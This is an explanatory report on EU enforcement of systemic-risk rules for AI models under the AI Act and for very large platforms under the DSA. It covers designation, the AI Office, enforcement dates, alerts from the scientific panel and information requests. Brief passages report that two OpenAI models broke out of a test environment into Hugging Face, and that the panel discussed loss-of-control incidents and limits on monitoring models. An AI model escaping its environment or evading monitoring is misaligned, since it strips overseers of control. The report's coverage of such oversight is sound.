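# How the EU enforces its systemic-risk rules for AI models and for very large online platforms

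## The two laws and their common enforcer

Two European Union laws require technology companies to look for "systemic risks" in their own products and reduce them. The older one is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), which covers online platforms and search engines. The AI Act, which followed in 2024, covers artificial intelligence generally and has a chapter on the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter and the strictest part of the DSA. Under either law, it can demand documents, open a case, order changes and impose a fine. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA and, for models under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

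"Systemic risk" means something different in each law. Under the DSA, the risk comes from a service's reach, because so many people use it that its flaws can affect an election or public health. Under the AI Act, it comes from what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network, and a model can have that ability even with very few users.

### What very large platforms and search engines must do

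The DSA's extra duties apply to any online platform or search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated as very large. Under the DSA's wording, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the Commission can use the company's own user figures or other information, but if it uses other information, the company gets ten working days to comment first. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. A service that stays below the threshold for a full year loses its designation and the extra duties, as the porn site Stripchat did in May 2025.

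The core of the regime is a yearly cycle. First the provider (the company that answers for the service) must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the service's design or from the way people use it. Lawmakers listed four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

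The provider must assess how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and data practices contribute to those risks. It must repeat the assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The company must then mitigate the risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The law lists possible measures, such as redesigning the interface, changing the ranking algorithm and checking users' ages, but leaves the choice to the company. Disputes over mitigation are therefore likely to be about whether the company did enough, which is harder to settle than whether it did anything.

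An independent auditor, whom the company pays, then checks the result at least once a year and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. Under the DSA text of the Council of the European Union, the company must also publish the risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. It can leave out confidential parts but must still send them to the Commission.

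*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the remaining duties, which include offering a recommendation feed that does not rely on profiling, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and giving researchers access to data. Designated companies also pay the Commission an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to cover the cost of supervising them. Providers of AI models pay no such fee.

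### What providers of AI models must do

A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market has the basic duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. Heavier duties apply if the model counts as a "model with systemic risk", either because it has "high-impact capabilities" or because the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

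Under the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model with high-impact capabilities is automatically classified as posing systemic risk, whereas the DSA places no extra duties on a platform until the Commission designates it as very large. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

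Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the regulator on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

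Article 55 goes further. The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise while the model is still in development
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

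The article does not list the risks, but the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material.

Companies may use an official code of practice to show that they comply, at least until a formal technical standard exists. Those that do not adhere to the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

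Article 55 of the AI Act does not require a yearly independent audit or a published risk assessment. By the time the Commission suspects a platform of a breach, it and the public should already have audited reports on that platform. For a model, the text of the AI Act alone may give the Commission little more than a notification and any incidents the provider has reported, so it has to request the rest.

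### Who enforces what

By default, the country where a company has its main EU establishment enforces the DSA against it, through a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator (*Article 56*). For very large services, the Commission alone enforces the extra duties described above (Articles 33 to 43). The Commission also shares with the home country the power to enforce these services' ordinary DSA duties, such as handling users' complaints, but the home country can act only where the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement.

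Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over the whole chapter on general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers. They can also ask the AI Office for help if they cannot complete their own investigation because they lack information about an underlying model. The AI Office must then provide the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

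The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the AI Office is to be read as a reference to the Commission, so a demand from the Office is legally a demand from the Commission. Some EU agencies, such as the European Medicines Agency, have their own legal personality. The Commission must review by August 2028 whether to strengthen the Office, and must report by August 2029 on the possible need for an EU agency. For now, a fine on an AI company would come from the same political body that fines platforms, not from an independent regulator. The Office must inform or consult the AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, at certain steps, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office.

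National authorities supervise most AI systems. The Act distinguishes the model, which is the trained component, from the system, which is the product a person uses. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, rather than a national authority, supervises systems that EU institutions use.

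### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed that division in July 2026 by amending the AI Act. The AI Office could already monitor a system when the same company had made both the system and its underlying model. It is now "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems, which national authorities must leave to it.

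One group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its corporate group. National authorities still supervise some of these: systems tied to regulated products such as toys and lifts, systems for critical infrastructure, certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide, and systems for the administration of justice. The other group consists of systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or are built into one. This group includes systems built on any company's model, and the text lists no exceptions.

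The AI Office's control over these systems covers the company that provides them and firms in the same group that use them. National authorities still oversee other users. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's control, it can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

The transfer came with new powers in Articles 75a to 75d, which are much like the DSA's: information requests, inspections of business premises, binding commitments, fines and daily penalties. These powers apply only to AI systems, so for models the AI Office still has to use the separate powers in Articles 88 to 94 and 101.

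### OpenAI under both laws

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) described this as a first for an AI chatbot. The European Commission's list of designated services gives ChatGPT 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, a figure supplied by OpenAI, compared with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search. The Commission had not yet published the decision when it last updated the list on 6 November, so its full reasons for treating a chatbot as a search engine were still unknown.

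The extra duties take effect some time after designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives it as January 2027. Under either deadline, OpenAI has been designated but does not yet owe a risk assessment under the DSA in early December.

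Which law applies depends on what OpenAI has done:

- **Building and securing the model.** Training records, copyright policy and the public summary of training content fall under Article 53 of the AI Act. Tests for dangerous abilities, protection of the model against theft and reports of serious incidents fall under Article 55. All of this would apply even if OpenAI closed ChatGPT and sold its models only to other businesses.
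- **Running the service.** The DSA covers what happens when 159 million people use ChatGPT: whether its answers spread illegal content, mislead voters or damage the mental health of minors, and whether OpenAI assessed and reduced those risks.
- **Designing the product.** ChatGPT is also an AI system under the AI Act. It must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, mark the content it generates, and stay clear of banned practices such as harmful exploitation of vulnerable people. The AI Office enforces these rules on two separate grounds, since ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own model and is also a designated search engine.

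One incident can fall under the DSA, the AI Act's bans and the AI Act's duties for model providers. If ChatGPT encouraged a distressed teenager to self-harm, the DSA covers risks to minors and to mental well-being, the AI Act's bans could apply to the product, and the model's provider may have failed to mitigate harmful manipulation. According to the amendment's preamble, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties are the "first point of entry" for AI systems that are very large services or part of one. The AI Office may still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. OpenAI's first DSA assessment of ChatGPT is not yet due, so there is no assessment to start from.

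The preamble also restricts the Commission from using information from a case under one law to enforce the other unless the company agrees. A preamble is not binding by itself, but Article 75a has a similar rule in its operative text. The AI Office may use information it collects with its powers over systems only for the AI Act. The Commission could therefore have to ask OpenAI for the same document twice, once under each law.

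### The steps of a case

The table lists the articles for each step. The AI Act has no article on how to open formal proceedings over a model, so the Commission set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the Procedural Regulation.

| Step | DSA | AI Act, models | AI Act, systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: who is covered | Art. 33 | Arts. 51–52 | Art. 75(1) |
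| Trigger: first suspicion | Art. 65 | Arts. 89–90 | Arts. 75(2a), 75a(2), 85 |
| Information | Art. 67 | Art. 91 | Art. 75a(3) |
| Evaluation or inspection | Arts. 69, 72 | Art. 92 | Art. 75a(4), (6) |
| Proceedings | Arts. 66, 73(2), 79 | Arts. 94, 101(2); Procedural Regulation | Arts. 75a(2), 75c(2), 75d |
| Order or binding commitments | Arts. 70, 71, 73 | Art. 93 | Arts. 75b, 75c(3) |
| Fine or daily penalty | Arts. 74, 76 | Art. 101 | Arts. 75c(4)–(5), 99 |

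## When the AI Office's powers began

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the Commission can now fine a company for what it did during the "gap year" between August 2025 and August 2026.

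### Where the three dates come from

Article 113 of the Act sets a default start date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions. Point (b) brings several parts forward to 2 August 2025, including Chapter V (the duties of model providers), Chapter VII (the AI Board, the scientific panel and other governance bodies) and Chapter XII (penalties), "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for model providers. The powers to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes are in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, so they began on 2 August 2026.

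The Commission gives August 2026 as the date from which the AI Office can investigate and fine, for example on its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In early 2025, however, it wrote in guidelines that the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties would all apply from 2 August 2025. Before the Commission gave the later date, the law firm Simmons & Simmons concluded from Article 113, in its note *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), that the AI Office would probably have to wait until August 2026 to use either power.

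The 2027 date comes from Article 111(3), which covers models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025". Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time, whether through a download, a cloud service or an app. A company therefore gets no extra time for a model it released in the United States in July 2025 but not in the EU until that September. If it released the model in the EU in July, it keeps the extra time even if it goes on selling the model after 2 August 2025.

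The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not change the dates for models. Point (b) has the same wording in the original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and in the amended text from Osborne Clarke. Article 111(3) also still contains the 2027 deadline for models, although the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* omits it.

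### Three models, three start dates

Suppose one company released three models in the EU, in March 2025, December 2025 and September 2026.

| First release in the EU | Provider must comply | AI Office can enforce those duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | by 2 August 2027 | from 2 August 2027 |
| December 2025 | from release | from 2 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | from release | from release |

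The company had to publish a summary of the December model's training content when it released the model. If it did not, the AI Office could complain but had no formal power to require one until the following August. For the September model, the Office could have used that power from the day of release.

The middle row includes GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3, which all came out in the gap year. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives all three as examples of general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify for the extra time.

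It is less certain than the table suggests when the Commission's enforcement powers reach the March model. Article 111(3) postpones only the provider's duties and does not mention the Commission's powers, although PPC Land (2026) gave August 2027 as the date when those powers reach older models. The Commission cannot fine a company for missing a deadline that is still months away, but it could argue that it may already request information about an older model or test it for systemic risks. The question matters less with every new release, because AI companies often replace their leading models and the new ones get no extra time to comply.

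### What the AI Office could do in the gap year

The AI Office had no formal investigative powers in the first year that the rules for AI models applied. Companies already had to notify it of models with systemic risk, report serious incidents and hand over technical documentation on request. A company that refused would have broken the law, but the Office could not have fined it.

Beyond that, the Office relied on cooperation. The Commission expected providers to "informally collaborate" with its technical staff, and its AI Act Service Desk describes "technical compliance dialogues" about how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. These talks have continued since August 2026. The Office calls them its first tool of choice and plans to use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

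For more serious concerns, the Commission planned to rely on "qualified alerts", which are reasoned warnings about a model from the scientific panel. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the Commission's view that the AI Office could act on these alerts from August 2025. But the panel did not exist yet. Experts could apply until 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (Foxxe Labs, *EU AI Act Enforcement Framework Takes Shape*, 2026), so nobody could send an alert for ten of the twelve months.

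The legal basis for alerts was also doubtful. Article 90, which covers them, is in Chapter IX, which by Simmons & Simmons' reading did not apply until August 2026. The Commission's best counterargument is that Chapter V, which did apply, allows it to designate a model as posing systemic risk after an alert. But designation would only have given the provider more duties that the Office could not yet enforce.

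The Commission did have full powers under the DSA. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over the chatbot Grok in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. It could do so because X was a designated platform. OpenAI had no designated service at the time, so the Commission could not have used the DSA's rules for very large services against it.

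### Arguments for and against the delay

According to the Act's preamble, one reason for the staggered start was that the governance bodies should be working before the rest of the law applies. Companies also had a good case for some leeway, because the Commission received the finished code of practice on 10 July 2025 and published its guidelines on who counts as a provider on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began. Mätzler and Jokic note in *General-purpose AI models* that the Commission kept to August 2025 although industry had pressed for a later start.

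The gap year also gave companies a reason to sign the voluntary code. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promised that during the first year the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. More than 25 companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*, but Meta refused. It is hard to know how much the promise contributed, because signing also gave companies an easier way to prove compliance.

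The main drawback of the late start was that the AI Office depended on what companies chose to tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post" (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He called on the Office to use its powers more actively. If those powers had begun earlier, the Office could have demanded documents as soon as it heard of the incident, instead of waiting until 2 August. It would not necessarily have heard any sooner, since it cannot ask about an incident it does not know about.

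The Commission seems to have needed the time, because much of the preparation finished very late. The scientific panel was not in place until June 2026 and first met shortly before enforcement began. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff days before the start. National governments were even slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had a contact point on the Commission's list. This does not delay cases about models, because the AI Office handles those alone.

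The Procedural Regulation was late too. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and planned to adopt the final text by the end of June. It adopted the regulation on 20 July and published it the next day. The rules entered into force on 10 August, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) confirms. For eight days, the Commission had the power to fine model providers but no procedural rules in force for doing so. This probably had no practical effect, since the Commission can request information and test models before it opens formal proceedings.

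### Can the Commission fine conduct from the gap year?

Article 101 allows fines for, among other things, ignoring a formal request for information, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. None of these three could have happened in the gap year, because the Commission could not yet make such requests. It is unclear whether fines can cover breaches of the duties themselves during that year, such as a missing copyright policy or a late notification.

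The argument for fining companies over conduct before August 2026 begins with their duties, which were already binding. Article 113 delayed the fines in Article 101 but not the duties in Chapter V, so a company that ignored Chapter V in November 2025 was breaking the law. Article 101 covers any provider that "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation" and sets no start date for those infringements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Procedural Regulation, gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine and does not exclude conduct before August 2026. Companies can hardly claim surprise, because the maximum fine had been public since July 2024.

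A company could reply that, under the same published text, Article 101 would not apply until August 2026. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one "applicable at the time the criminal offence was committed", and the Commission had no penalty to apply in the year before then. AI Act fines are administrative rather than criminal, but the Court of Justice has held that the ban on retroactive penalties also covers competition fines, for example in its 2005 *Dansk Rørindustri* judgment. Companies that signed the code could also argue that they relied on the promise of good faith. This argument has weaknesses, because the promise concerned commitments under the code, and the Commission warned in the same FAQ that it would enforce "full compliance with all obligations" from August 2026.

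The Commission did not address the question when it announced the start of enforcement, and no court has ruled on it. The answer probably depends largely on whether the breach had ended by 2 August 2026.

If a company released a model in December 2025 and has never published the training summary, it is still in breach today, so the Commission can fine it for the period since August 2026 without any retroactivity. The parties could still argue about the size of the fine, because Article 101 makes the duration of an infringement a factor and the company would want the months before August 2026 left out.

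Suppose a company notified the AI Office of a powerful model two months late, in January 2026, and has complied ever since. A fine would punish only conduct from before fines were available, so the company would seem to have a strong objection. The Commission would face less legal risk if it fined companies only for conduct since 2 August 2026 and used earlier events as evidence, for instance to show that a company knew about a problem.

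### How the DSA started

Article 93 of the DSA gave the Commission supervisory powers over very large services from 16 November 2022, before it had designated any. The first designations came on 25 April 2023 and covered 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their extra duties began four months later, in late August.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in October 2023 and opened its first proceedings, against X, on 18 December, less than four months after X's duties began. Under the AI Act, the Commission could not have opened a case against a model provider in the first twelve months of the duties. A fair comparison of how fast it acts under the two laws therefore has to count from August 2026 for AI models, not from August 2025.

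## Alerts and complaints that can start an investigation

The Commission can start looking into an AI model or a very large platform on its own initiative, but outsiders often know about a problem first. Under the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and companies that build products on someone else's model can formally complain about its provider. The DSA has no such expert panel, and its cases draw on information from national regulators, auditors, researchers, campaign groups and users.

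By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the press had reported a single qualified alert.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either of two things, under the text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page:

- a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk

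The panel can rely on the first ground without suspecting that anyone broke the law, since a model could pose a concrete risk even if its provider carried out all its duties. The Act does not define such a risk, though it probably excludes harm confined to one country and general worries about AI.

The second ground is useful when a provider has not notified the Commission of a powerful model. Suppose a company says it trained a model with slightly less computation than the threshold of 10^25 operations, but experts estimate from the model's size and training data that it used far more. An alert could lead the Commission to treat the model as one with systemic risk.

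The alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without the AI Office's permission. To send it, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 of 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this effect, because they must cover voting by "silence procedure", which counts anyone who does not object by a deadline as agreeing. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it there.

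The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request changes to it. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert.

The two weeks start only when the alert is "complete", so the Office may have more time if it needs further information. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the Office asks for more test results on 10 March, and the panel supplies them on 20 March. The Office then has until 3 April. The deadline covers only the decision to act. The Office could meet it by deciding to send the provider a list of questions, and the answers might take much longer.

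### Why an alert may lead to nothing

The Commission can choose whether to investigate after an alert. The binding text of Article 90 provides only that it "may" exercise its powers, after informing the AI Board. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, makes the response sound automatic by stating that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

This discretion is defensible because the panel could be wrong, or the Office could already be working on the same problem. If every alert forced an investigation, 31 outside experts could decide how a small evaluation unit spends its time.

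It is harder to see why the Office can close an alert without explanation. The 2025 regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The Office must inform the Board before it takes a measure, but not when it decides against one. A closed alert could therefore remain known only to the Office and the panel.

The panel has most likely not sent any alerts. None have been reported, and the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions none, though it would have been a natural place to do so. The lack of reports is not conclusive, because alerts may not have to be published. The panel's secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except for confidential material, but the regulation does not clearly extend this duty to alerts.

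### Who sits on the panel

The panel has 60 members, the most the rules allow, and they serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission, and others come from independent research, civil society and bodies linked to the public sector. Their expertise includes testing what models can do, cyberattacks, providers' own security and measuring computing power. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

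At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Up to twelve of the current 60 members can therefore come from elsewhere, and eleven do, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. The contract rule covers the members themselves and does not mention their employers, so a member whose research institute does paid testing for an AI company would have to declare this work but would not automatically be excluded.

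The panel depends more on the Commission than on the companies. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat. The Commission pays members only for work that the AI Office has requested, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. The rules allow this, but people with full-time jobs have less reason to spend weeks on an alert than on a task the Office has set.

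### What the panel has done so far

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which companies lost control of their models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Afterwards, the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The second regular meeting, held on 23 November, was the first that members attended in person. The AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, loss of control, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological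 and nuclear risks.

So far, the panel has advised on cases the AI Office was already pursuing. Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what to study first.

### How the panel can get information from a provider

Under Article 91(3) of the AI Act, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, but it cannot demand them itself. The 2025 regulation makes such requests fairly difficult. A rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, has to make the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 members) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the panel could not do its task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs.

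The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task can see the answer, for a limited time, and the Office can refuse them access if it foresees a security risk.

Preparing an alert is one of the panel's tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so members should be able to use this route to gather evidence for an alert. But the Commission and the secretariat appoint rapporteurs, so members who start work on an alert by themselves may not have a rapporteur and would have to ask for one before they could request documents.

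If three members want a public hearing with outside groups, the chair can also ask the secretariat to organise one. A hearing could bring in evidence from security researchers or a provider's customers, but it is a poor way to collect confidential information because the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded.

### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89 of the AI Act gives "downstream providers", such as a travel agency whose booking assistant runs on OpenAI's model, the right to complain to the Commission. The complaint must name a contact at the model provider, describe the facts and explain which rules the provider broke, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*.

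The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company can report suspected breaches of any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, from missing documentation to poor cybersecurity. It fills in a form in any official EU language and emails it to the AI Office, preferably with evidence. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially and to tell companies if their complaint is ineligible. It gives no deadline for a decision and does not promise to investigate.

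The travel agency would quickly notice if OpenAI failed to tell it what the model can and cannot do, but it would be much less likely to know whether OpenAI had tested the model properly for dangerous abilities. It might also hesitate to complain about a supplier its product depends on, particularly since it cannot complain anonymously.

Only downstream providers have a formal right to complain about a model provider. A novelist who believes that a company trained a model on her books in breach of Article 53 has no such right. She also cannot use the European Commission's general form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, because it covers AI systems under the AI Office's control and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. She could still write to the Commission, which is free to act on what she sends, or sue under copyright law.

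The third channel is an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a company that provides or uses AI, such as employees. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes it alongside the two complaint forms.

### Where DSA cases come from

The DSA's closest equivalent to a qualified alert is a request from a national Digital Services Coordinator under Article 65. A coordinator can ask the Commission to assess a very large service if the coordinator suspects a breach of the extra duties, or a systematic breach of other DSA rules that seriously affects users in its country. The request must contain almost the same information as an alert. But the coordinator has to suspect an infringement, whereas the panel can act on a risk alone. The Commission may decline in both cases, and Article 65 sets no two-week deadline.

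The Commission gets most of its evidence without such requests. When it opened proceedings against X in December 2023, it relied on X's risk assessment, transparency report and answers to a request for information. It used similar material for its case against the shopping platform Temu in October 2024, along with information from national authorities and other third parties. The yearly audits are another source, and Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain internal platform data to study systemic risks. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to data about models.

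Campaign groups have also prompted action. In February 2024 four organisations, including European Digital Rights and Global Witness, complained to the Commission that LinkedIn let advertisers use people's membership of LinkedIn groups to target them by sensitive characteristics. The Commission sent LinkedIn questions in March, and in June the company switched the feature off in Europe without formal proceedings. Individual users also have a right to complain, but to their national coordinator rather than the Commission.

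The Commission can act quickly under the DSA when the evidence comes from a government. Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024 and then declassified intelligence about a suspected influence campaign on TikTok. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December, 23 days after the vote.

### Does an expert panel speed up detection?

The argument for the panel is that its members can spot a dangerous ability before the AI Office does. Many of them study advanced models for a living, and they outnumber the 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit. They can report a suspicion without proving it, and the Office must then respond within weeks.

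The worry is that oversight is limited to what companies disclose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about things such as computing power and test results.

This worry is weaker for models that are already public. An expert who suspects that a released model can help someone break into a power company's network can test it without relying on the provider's report. If the model can be downloaded, the expert can also test it with its safeguards removed. The panel could well find such a problem before the Office does or the provider admits to it.

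The worry seems justified for what happens inside a company. An outside expert cannot test an unreleased model or see a security failure in a laboratory. The right to request information does not help much, because the panel needs to know roughly what to ask for. The Commission would also receive the documents before the panel could vote on an alert about them, so the alert could help the Office understand the evidence but would not be how the Office found out.

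The escape of OpenAI's models, for example, was public by 28 July 2026, when Stan reported on it, and the panel held its special meeting 73 days later. That is slow for a body meant to raise alarms, although the AI Office would have learned little from an alert that it could not read in the news. Before the disclosure, the panel had no obvious way to learn of the escape. The provider's own staff are best placed to report such an incident early, and the whistleblower tool is the only one of the three channels designed for them.

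## Information requests

When the Commission suspects a problem, it usually starts by asking the company for documents, under Article 91 of the AI Act for models and Article 67 of the DSA for very large platforms and search engines. The two articles share much of their wording, but the DSA also lets the Commission question other people and order a company not to delete anything.

### What the Commission can demand from a model provider

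The Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to write under Articles 53 and 55, such as its account of how it trained and tested the model. *Article 91* also lets it demand "any additional information" that it needs to assess whether the provider complies. This could cover raw test results, internal emails or the log of a security incident. The Commission must be able to explain why it needs the information, but it does not have to suspect a breach first.

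A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not fix the length of the deadline. A provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. Under the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

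The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, but the provider cannot insist on one. A dialogue can save time because the Office may not know which documents exist or what the provider calls them.

A provider has reason to be wary of a structured dialogue, because the invitation restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine. A request for information also restarts it. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission sent a request in August 2029, the Commission would have until August 2034 to impose a fine. Further requests could extend the deadline to September 2036 at the latest, ten years after the breach ended, not counting any time spent in court.

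A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains "fully responsible" if the reply is wrong or incomplete. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for a careless mistake, but not for one that the provider could not reasonably have avoided.

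### Simple requests and requests by decision

The DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, has two forms of information request. After a "simple request", the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, but not for failing to answer. If it makes the request "by decision", it can also fine the company for not answering and add a penalty for each day the answer is late. It must then tell the company that it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

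Article 91 of the AI Act has only one form of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring it or answering it badly. As the law is written, an AI company that ignores its first request is therefore more exposed to a fine than a platform that does the same. The AI Act's maximum fine for a false answer is also higher, at 3% of turnover compared with 1% under the DSA.

In practice the AI Office seems to follow the DSA's two steps. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that does not reply can expect a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

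Article 91 does not require a second request. One possible reason to send one is that the article obliges the Commission to warn of fines for false answers but not of fines for silence. A provider warned only about false answers could complain that it did not know it could be fined for not replying.

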